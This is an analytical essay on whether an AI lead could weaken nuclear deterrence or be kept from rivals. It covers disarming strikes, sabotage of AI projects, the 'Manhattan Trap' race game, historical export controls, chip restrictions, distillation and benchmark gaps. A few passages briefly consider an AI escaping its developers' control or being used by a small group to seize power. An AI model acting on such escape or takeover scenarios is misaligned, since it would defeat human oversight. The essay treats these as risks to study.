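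Missile defence could stop some of the missiles that an attack failed to destroy. Pimpale reports that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. They would stop only about 24 of 300 missiles. But if an attack left only 15 missiles, the United States could fire about three interceptors at each, and on average only one or two missiles would get through. That assumes the missiles carry one warhead each and no decoys, and that the interceptors don't all fail for the same reason.

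Experts disagree about whether a partial success would be good enough for the attacker. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that losing even a few cities would be so terrible that it would make a partial success pointless. The American government has long tried to limit the damage an enemy could do, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The government's view of the damage seems right, but it doesn't follow that a leader would accept the loss of two cities. That would depend on what the leader expected to happen otherwise. A government might take a risk to prevent its own destruction that it would never take to dominate a rival.

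Nuclear weapons can also deter actions far short of an all-out attack. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but Winter-Levy argues that the United States can't force Russia to give way on anything Russia considers vital, because Russia can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. The outcome depends on which side cares more and will run the greater risk, so the richer or better-armed country doesn't automatically win.

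### How AI might help an attacker

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could undermine nuclear deterrence because the main obstacle to a disarming strike is cost. In Pimpale's scenario, AI that does most of the design and office work could make military equipment about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leader could then buy huge networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors that nobody can afford now. The scenario doesn't require superintelligence or better robots.

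He illustrates the argument with missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can afford more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

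Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve by automating office work alone. In the accounts of two American rocket companies that Pimpale uses, research and administration make up between about half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that for nothing, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of what they were. The rest goes on building and launching rockets, though Pimpale points out that some of this money also pays for engineers, and that components would become cheaper too. For example, an instrument that tells a satellite which way it is facing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. So his estimate isn't impossible, but AI would have to make manufacturing much cheaper as well.

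Submarines would be the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Pimpale thinks satellites could detect the wakes of some submarines and underwater drones could follow them. AI could also combine faint signals from many sensors. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a century of undersea research done in ten years, which they say isn't pure speculation. Researchers have long tried to use AI to detect the slight magnetic disturbance a submarine causes, and AI may help them find new superconductors for more sensitive detectors, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough by early 2026.

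Winter-Levy replies that watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones and sensors, and that many would have to operate in waters the rival controls. The rival could jam them, or mislead them by playing recordings of submarines. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That estimate is less reassuring if AI speeds up research, because at ten times the normal pace 20 years of progress would take two, though many of the countermeasures would still work.

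The United States has had an advantage of this kind before. From the 1960s to the 1980s it was often able to track Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says this never came close to making a disarming strike possible. Pimpale is less sure. He describes a secret American study from 1983, which found that under generous assumptions a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. At the time, the navy could also follow almost all Soviet submarines. But nobody in power trusted these capabilities enough to act on them.

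Missiles on trucks may be easier to find. AI can search far more satellite images than human analysts can, and narrow down the area an attacker would have to hit. Pimpale adds that Russia and China keep these trucks at known garrisons in peacetime, so he thinks a surprise attack would have the best chance. Lalwani points out that a country could respond by covering roads with netting or building decoys. It could also dig tunnels, and none of these measures requires advanced AI.

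Missile defence would have to improve enormously. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He needs so many partly because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. They would cost $1 trillion before launch at $10 million each, but only $10 billion at $100,000 each, so his proposal depends heavily on his cost forecast. Even a perfect shield against missiles wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a harbour.

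Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most uncertain threat. A successful attack on a rival's command system might delay its response long enough for other weapons to hit their targets. But nuclear powers have backup systems, some of them non-digital, and command bunkers 700 metres underground. They have also prepared for the death of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically. Pimpale also doubts that AI could simply hack into a rival's early-warning system, though it might make the operators less confident in what they saw.

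### Why a leader might not trust the plan

An attacker could test each satellite or missile separately, but it couldn't rehearse the whole attack against the real target. It also couldn't safely test a cyberattack on the rival's command system, because the rival might detect it and think a war was starting. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe this and risk the country's largest cities on the AI being right about every decoy.

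Secret preparation would make this problem worse, since a spy could expose the plan and the rival could change its defences without the attacker knowing. Pimpale therefore also considers a leader that shows its strength openly. The rival might give in without a fight if it believed it had no chance. But it might not believe the leader's claim, and it would have time to hide its weapons or build more.

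Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build all of this once its AI lead was large enough, and puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model counts the lead as extra time for the attacker. On these estimates, an attack would succeed only if the rival needed more than about one and a half to four and a half years to prepare a defence. New submarines may take longer than that, but decoys and netting take much less time. The rival could also start on them at once, without waiting for its own AI to catch up, so the length of the lead might not matter.

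Pimpale answers that the leader's AI could get around each countermeasure before the rival thought of another. He also expects the lead to grow as AI contributes more to its own development. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which he thinks could cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands. This might also make a leader less reluctant to attack, but only if it was confident that no large warheads would hit it in return.

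Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion. Winter-Levy thinks this depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened countries can adapt. Covering the ocean with sensors would take time, and other countries would see it happening. But if AI suddenly became much better at interpreting data that the United States already collects, China might not notice or respond. Winter-Levy still expects armed forces to need time to test such a system and plan around it. This is a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few weeks would be enough, but a weaker one if an AI has escaped its developers' control, because such an AI wouldn't need a president's approval and might not mind losing cities.

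### Whether rivals would wait

A country falling behind might not wait to see whether its nuclear weapons still worked as a deterrent. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. If AI improves gradually, the weaker country loses more by starting a war than by letting the leader continue. If AI might suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage, attacking first could look like the smaller risk.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this danger. It argues that states will sabotage any project that seems close to dominance, and that fear of sabotage will discourage everyone from trying. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state might begin with spying and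 secret cyberattacks, such as one to spoil a training run, and bomb data centres only if those failed. To keep such a conflict limited, the paper recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would respond and build data centres away from cities.

For this to work, a rival has to know when a project is getting close. Large data centres are easy to see, but satellite images can't show what the AI inside has learned. Pruet and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI will make important discoveries with hardly any outward sign. A government might act too late if it waited for proof, or attack a project that was years from success if it acted on suspicion.

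Sabotage might also delay a project only briefly. A developer can keep copies of a trained model in many places, and a large company can move its work to another data centre. Pimpale thinks attacks on AI projects would help only if they came early, before the leader had trained AIs that were good enough. The evidence of danger would also be weakest at that stage.

The threat to bomb a data centre may also be hard to believe. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. A government that bombed a data centre would be attacking a nuclear power first, to prevent something that might never happen. Secret sabotage would be safer, and each side probably already expects some of it from the other. But the prospect of losing a few months to sabotage might not deter a government.

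### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reason given for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. Advocates of an American project believe the first country to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If they are right, China has strong reason to steal the technology or attack the project before it is finished. Theft could leave the United States without a lasting lead, and preventing theft would make an attack more likely.

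They see only three ways the United States could avoid this. China might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, but they doubt it could, because it would need so much electricity, equipment and staff. Or China might hold back because it thought it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time for safety.

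Winning would bring two more dangers. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the rapid progress needed to get so far ahead would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the project learned to control the AI, the few people in charge could use it to take over their own country. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that a government should want both sides to hold back, even if it cares only about its own security.

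They represent the choice with numbers, in which higher is better:

| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **Country A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each country does best if both hold back, but if one is going to race, the other should race too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. With these numbers, country A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that B will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did.

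This result depends on giving the winner of a race a value of only 2. If winning alone were worth 9, A would need to be more than 50% confident that B would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks a careful American project could control its AI and remain democratic will choose a high value, so the table won't persuade them. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that winning would be dangerous, but they don't estimate how dangerous.

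They give an example of how a government might compare the risks. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race. An agreement that reduced the 20% to less than 10% would reverse the decision, even if some risk of cheating remained.

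Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. This looks less likely now than in 2024, because the companies that sell AI to the public also use it to speed up their own research. Pimpale is more pessimistic about agreements because he thinks a country with a large lead would gain nothing from a treaty that protected only the follower. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the leader also needs protection, from its own AI and from a desperate rival.

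### Leads that governments misjudged

All of these decisions depend on knowing who is ahead and by how much, and governments have been badly wrong about this in both directions. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American predictions of the first Soviet atomic test, which took place in August 1949:

| Who made the prediction | When | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
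| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | about 1951 |
| The physicist Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| The CIA | September 1948 | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

People with more secret information tended to make worse predictions about the Soviet bomb. Groves knew that the United States and its partners controlled nearly all of the world's known uranium, and he thought little of Soviet industry. He didn't allow for how much Stalin would sacrifice to get a bomb, or for what Soviet spies had learned from the Manhattan Project. The Soviet government also had reasons to mislead. In 1947 Molotov hinted that the secret of the bomb was already out, which might have discouraged an American attack. The government said nothing after its 1949 test, because it didn't want to provoke an attack before it had built more bombs.

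About ten years later Americans made the opposite mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many of them feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In 1958 intelligence analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 within about four years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories made missiles like sausages. By September 1961, satellite photographs had reduced the American estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States was well ahead.

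The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles made Americans fear falling behind, which helped to speed up their own missile programme. This contributed to a real Soviet disadvantage, one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, which set off the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

A mistaken fear of being behind has also led to sabotage. During the Second World War the Allies worried that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the Vemork plant in Norway, which made heavy water for German nuclear research. The plant was working again within months, so American aircraft bombed it, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying heavy water bound for Germany. But the German project was far from producing a bomb. The Allies risked little by attacking it, since they were already at war with Germany. A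 government that made the same mistake and sabotaged a nuclear-armed rival's AI project could start a war.

Leads in AI may be even harder to judge than leads in missiles. METR had inside access to Anthropic but could still estimate only roughly how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would probably have less information and would have to compare several companies in two countries.

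## Whether a leader can stop a technology from spreading

A leader that can't disarm its rivals might still try to keep the technology from them. It can delay them by making it more expensive to catch up, for example by banning exports. It might also prevent them from catching up, either by force or by controlling something they can't do without. But a lead can also speed up the technology's spread, because rivals see from the leader's success what is possible and spend more out of worry.

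Delay and prevention can be hard to tell apart. Jovanovic and Wang (2025), in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights*, assume that know-how passes from firms that have it to firms that don't:

dk/dt = γk(N − k)

N is the number of firms that could use an idea, k is the number that already do, and γ measures how easily the idea passes between them. Suppose one firm in 100 has the idea and half have it ten years later. If secrecy halves γ, reaching half of the firms takes 20 years, and if secrecy cuts γ by 90%, it takes 100 years, which for most purposes is equivalent to preventing the spread. The equation closely matches the early growth of the American car industry, which went from 3 firms in 1895 to more than 200 in 1910. But it leaves out firms that later make the same discovery independently, which secrecy does little to stop.

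### Britain's bans on machines and emigrants

For almost 150 years, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home. Parliament banned the export of stocking-knitting machines in 1696 and made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad in 1718. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists later laws covering other textile machinery, metalworking tools, and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather.

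Skilled workers left Britain despite a ban on their emigration. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had a water-powered mill running in Rhode Island. In 1824 a parliamentary committee reported that many able artisans had gone abroad and that stopping them was "extremely difficult, if not impossible", according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. Parliament lifted the ban the same year.

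The ban on exporting machinery lasted until 1843, though the government had been granting exceptions since the 1820s. William Gladstone, who proposed the repeal as president of the Board of Trade, explained in a speech recorded in Hansard that smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. If customs officers seized some of the pieces, hardly anyone else wanted them, so the owners could buy them back for a nominal sum and then export them. Smugglers could even insure against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on Jeremy's research.

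The ban raised rivals' costs for a while. Gladstone said that foreign manufacturers had once paid 50% above the British price for smuggled machines. By 1843 foreign manufacturers could buy machines of equal quality from Belgium for 20% to 30% above the British price. If Britain allowed exports, they would save only 5% to 10% on each machine after paying for transport and import duty. Machinery made up about 5% of the value of the goods it produced, so the ban added at most half a percent to a foreign manufacturer's costs.

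Gladstone also blamed the ban for creating a competitor. Belgium's machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was an exceptional year. Manufacturers in Zurich had given up making cotton machinery once Britain relaxed its rules, because they couldn't compete with Lancashire. They also wanted to buy flax machinery from Leeds, but would order it from France and Belgium if the ban on it continued. The ban therefore encouraged others to learn to build machines that they would otherwise have bought from Britain.

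Gladstone wanted the repeal, and much of his evidence came from machine-makers who hoped to export, so he may have exaggerated. Belgium also had coal, iron, and a machine industry founded by William Cockerill, an English mechanic who had settled there in 1799. Besides the machines, a rival needed a great deal of tacit knowledge to run them, as Juhász and Steinwender (2023) note in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*. The French revolutionary government helped acquire machines through spies, had technical books translated, and sometimes paid British mechanics who came in defiance of the ban.

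In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, the spinning machine that Slater copied, so the United States was about 21 years behind. Nobody can say how much of that delay came from the law and how much from the difficulty of the technology. Jeremy concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, however ingenious the officials were.

### Nuclear secrecy and the Baruch Plan

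The United States was a much stronger state with a much more dangerous secret to protect. Its scientists began protecting it before the Manhattan Project. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists, misled by their own measurements, chose heavy water, which was far scarcer. The German project had many other problems, so Fermi's silence may not have delayed it much.

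A country that stops publishing research can reveal what it is working on. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were trying to build a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

The bombing of Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb was possible. Within a week, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project, partly to settle what its scientists could discuss in public. The report left out how to build the bomb, but it described which ways of making plutonium and enriched uranium had worked. A Russian translation appeared early in 1946. Soviet spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had already supplied much of what the report left out.

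American and British officials also tried to buy up the world's uranium. The attempt failed because uranium was much more common than they had thought. The Soviet Union found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, then mined more uranium in eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia.

Refusing to share nuclear technology didn't stop allies from building their own bombs. An American law of 1946 cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to make the first bombs, and Britain tested its own in 1952. The Soviet Union helped China for several years, then refused to give it a sample bomb in June 1959. China named its first bomb "596" after the year and month of the refusal, and tested it in 1964.

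The Baruch Plan of June 1946 would have put uranium mines and all dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. This control would have been far harder to evade than a ban on sharing information. Inspectors would have had access to every country, and no government could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States promised to give up its bombs, but only after the system was working.

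The American timetable would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own project while the United States was still armed. The Soviet Union answered that the bombs should be destroyed before controls began, but then the United States would have disarmed without any way to check that others weren't building bombs. Stalin had already ordered a crash project in August 1945, so he might have rejected any plan that left him without a bomb.

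### Why non-proliferation did better

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all gave up their weapons programmes. Many other countries never wanted the bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, doesn't explain all of this. But the treaty and the controls around it limited the spread of nuclear weapons much better than secrecy had.

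One reason is that the controls apply to material rather than knowledge. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory began an experiment in which young physicists with no experience of weapons tried to design a bomb from public information. By 1967 they had a design that would probably have worked. Building it would still have required several kilograms of plutonium, or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium. Unlike a design, these materials can't be copied. Making either takes large, expensive plants, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure what goes in and out of the plants they know about.

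The treaty also offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power in return, and some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build bombs. Many also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, which gave the ally influence over them. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, but dropped the idea after the United States threatened to reconsider their alliance.

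The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty and wrote much of it together, when each already had thousands of nuclear weapons. Non-proliferation therefore kept these weapons from weaker countries after the strongest countries all had them. It never kept them from the leader's strongest rival, which is what the leader in a race would want.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been less successful against determined governments. India tested a bomb in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for enrichment machines from the Netherlands, used them for Pakistan's bomb, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Force has had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme.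 That programme ended only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors.

### Computer chips as a bottleneck

AI chips are the closest equivalent in AI to enriched uranium. They are physical objects, training the best models takes very large numbers of them, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The United States began restricting their sale to China in October 2022.

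Chinese companies have found several ways round the restrictions. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that $1 billion of banned chips had entered China in a few months. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that China Telecom used a data centre containing some of Nvidia's newest chips. Chinese developers also publish many of their models, so foreign companies with better chips can run them for customers the developers couldn't serve themselves.

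The largest gap in the controls was that Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of AI chips, largely because data centres there served Chinese customers.

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, used 2,048 chips of a similar kind to train its V3 model in 2024, and the largest training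 runs now use far more. The limit covers linked data centres as well as single ones, so a company can't avoid it by dividing a large training run among several linked centres.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible, used to advise that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power. The agency had asked Congress for a law to cover it. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, which the agency will decide case by case.

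Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, rents most of its training chips abroad. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot said the company expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all of its overseas computing power. Its next flagship model might slip to the middle of 2027. The newest model is on average three months old when releases come every six months, and six months old when they come once a year. The longer wait alone would therefore set Moonshot back by about three months on average, and by more if each release also brought a smaller improvement.

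That estimate assumes a complete cut-off, and Moonshot is already looking for chips in Europe. Other Chinese developers depend less on renting. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the new obstacles could together increase the Chinese lag from between three and six months to about nine months.

The difference in computing power is much larger than the difference in models. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest. Two sites can't show the ratio between the two countries, but all of China's data centres are affected by the same problem with chips. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best ones use more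 energy for the same work.

Sytsma points out that efficient methods like those behind DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, can help Chinese models catch up without narrowing the gap in data centres. A leader could then keep an economic advantage even if its technology spreads.

The controls have also given Huawei customers. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling a substantial part of the traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. But running a finished model is easier than training a new one. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), thinks 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

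Huawei's position resembles that of the Belgian machine-makers. If Nvidia could sell freely in China, fewer Chinese companies would put up with Huawei's chips while it improved them. But selling machines also helped foreigners compete with Britain in cloth, even as it helped Britain stay ahead in machines. The United States faces a similar trade-off, because selling chips would help it stay ahead in chips but would also help China compete in AI. A government that expects AI to become decisive within a few years should care more about its lead in AI than its lead in chips, because Huawei would need longer than that to catch up with Nvidia. If the contest lasts for decades, the case for selling is stronger.

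China would probably have tried to build its own chips even without the controls, since it had made this a national goal years earlier. It also has a harder task than Belgium had. A few good mechanics could copy a spinning machine, but an advanced chip factory depends on equipment from several countries, including the ASML machines that China can't buy.

### Learning from the leader's models

A rival without enough chips can still learn from a leader's finished models. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Business Times reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's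 Fable model to create Kimi K3. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation on an "industrial" scale.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials in July, according to Reuters. Developers everywhere do use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's design.

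Reuters's sources also disagreed about how much distillation matters, and neither side is impartial. An American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

American companies became better at blocking distillation. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because of these defences, according to one of the Business Times' unnamed sources. In the meantime it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with a new design that it says can match models about three to four times as large. This suggests that distillation was saving Z.AI time, but also that the company could make progress in other ways.

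Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects updates to existing models, while the shortage of computing power affects the huge training runs behind new flagship models. A developer needs a capable model of its own before it can learn much from someone else's. It also can't query an unreleased model, so if it relied only on distillation, it would always be behind. A leader could stop distillation entirely by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose the income from selling them.

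### Whether leaders would choose secrecy

Companies sell and share their technology because they usually gain by doing so. *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, by Bessen and Nuvolari, explains why this can be true even when they share it with competitors. Suppose an old method makes a product for $10 and a new one makes it for $6. As long as most producers still use the old method, the price stays near $10, and everyone with the new method earns about $4 on each sale. A firm that tells a rival about an improvement therefore loses little, and may learn something useful in return. In the paper's three nineteenth-century cases, firms kept earning high profits for a decade or more while they shared what they knew.

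The profits lasted because something kept the new method from spreading too fast, often a shortage of people with the skills to use it. AI companies may be in a similar position while people still do most of the world's office work, since human wages then help keep up the price of work AI can do. But these companies compete directly, and most of them now guard their best methods, so they evidently think they would lose something by sharing them.

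A country may want to keep its lead, but its companies profit from selling AI abroad even when the sales help other countries catch up, as Davidson noted in the argument about growth. A single national project would have more reason than several competing companies to refuse such sales.

Governments are also tempted to allow sales. In January 2026, ten months before it restricted remote access, the United States loosened its rules on chip exports. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that officials began to review sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. Secrecy also harms society more widely. In Jovanovic and Wang's model, slowing the spread of an idea raises the inventor's profits but makes society as a whole poorer.

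Kokotajlo, like Bostrom, expects leaks to decline sharply once AI does the research and rivals have nobody to bribe or recruit. He thinks stopping AIs from leaking would be much easier than stopping a whole industry of people. A leader further into an intelligence explosion should also be better at defending its computers. Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline, but suspects they account for only a small part of how technology spreads. He thinks rivals learned more from what OpenAI published and sold.

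Kokotajlo's argument is persuasive about secrets that people carry in their heads, though an automated laboratory would still have files to steal. The argument is weaker for anything the leader sells. He replies that people may be unable to understand products designed by a superintelligence, or may finish copying them only once they are obsolete. Whether he is right depends on how good the rivals' own AI is.

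No company has reached this stage. Anthropic still relies on human researchers, but it is already trying to control what outsiders learn. For example, it removed evidence from METR's report that might have helped other developers. Like the Smyth Report, the published version left out the details but still showed rivals what had worked, which for Anthropic was using AI to speed up research.

### What prevention would take

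Export bans and secrecy have only delayed the spread of a technology to rivals with enough skill and money. The delay was at most about 20 years for Britain's cotton machinery and four for the atomic bomb. The controls on AI chips seem so far to be causing a delay of months.

To prevent the spread of advanced AI, a leader would have to control the supply of chips much as inspectors control plutonium. It would need to know where all the large collections of chips were and what their owners were doing with them, and to keep other countries from making their own chips. It would also have to stop anyone from stealing or publishing a sufficiently capable model, because nobody can recall a file that people have downloaded.

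Even then, a fixed limit on chips would become less effective every year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. If the amount they needed fell by two-thirds a year, a task that takes 6,750 chips today would take 750 in two years. Nuclear inspectors have much less of this problem, since a bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium, as it did in 1945. Chips are also useful in almost every industry, so strict controls on them would do far more economic damage than strict controls on plutonium.

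A leader could get many weaker countries to accept such a system by offering them access to its AI in return, as the nuclear powers offered help with reactors. China would have little reason to accept unless the same limits applied to the United States, and then the system would no longer protect an American lead. To impose the limits on China alone, the United States would have to be able to override a nuclear-armed state on a matter that state considered vital. If it could do that, it would already have much of the power that keeping the technology to itself was supposed to provide.

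## How quickly rivals have matched the leading AI systems

In late 2026 the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were weeks apart by most measures. The best models that anyone could download, most of them Chinese, were roughly two to six months behind. These estimates depend on which tests researchers use and how they convert score differences into time.

### From points to months

The best models usually all score near the maximum on a test within one to three years, and the test is then no longer useful for comparing them. Epoch AI therefore combines more than 50 tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

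Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on 9 November 2026. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress.

Yet OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra only eight days later, and Epoch reported that it roughly tied with Fable 5.2. OpenAI had been developing its model at the same time as Anthropic, much as both superpowers were building satellites before either had launched one. The best score would normally take four months to rise by five points, but a competitor that has already done most of the work may need much less time.

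How many months a gap in scores represents also depends on how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. At the older pace, five points would have equaled about eight months of progress. Between April and November 2026, the best score rose by about 13 points in less than seven months, and at that pace five points equal less than three months.

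A follower that has stayed four months behind since 2023 is now further behind in ability, because progress has sped up. Kokotajlo's analogy is two cars accelerating on a motorway ramp, where the distance between them grows even though the second car stays the same number of seconds behind.

### The leading companies

GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, longer than any model since. Epoch AI counted 17 more leading models up to June 2026, and they held the highest score for a median of about seven weeks.

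Like Samsung with its memory chips, OpenAI has sometimes stayed ahead through several models in a row. It held the top score for seven months, from the release of o3 in April 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. A more useful measure is therefore how long another company took to match each model. The table uses Epoch's scores for some of the models that have led since 2023.

| Model | Released | Matched by | Days |
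|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 84 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |
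| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 8 |

Some of these matches are borderline. Fable 5, for example, scored 0.3 points less than GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference far too small to mean anything. The intervals have become shorter partly because companies release new models more often, and a company can bring a release forward when a competitor overtakes it. But the leading companies seem to have moved much closer together since 2023, when nobody could match GPT-4 for almost a year.

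The lead changed hands just as often on the Intelligence Index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in September 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead by late October. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 passed it in November with a score of 65.

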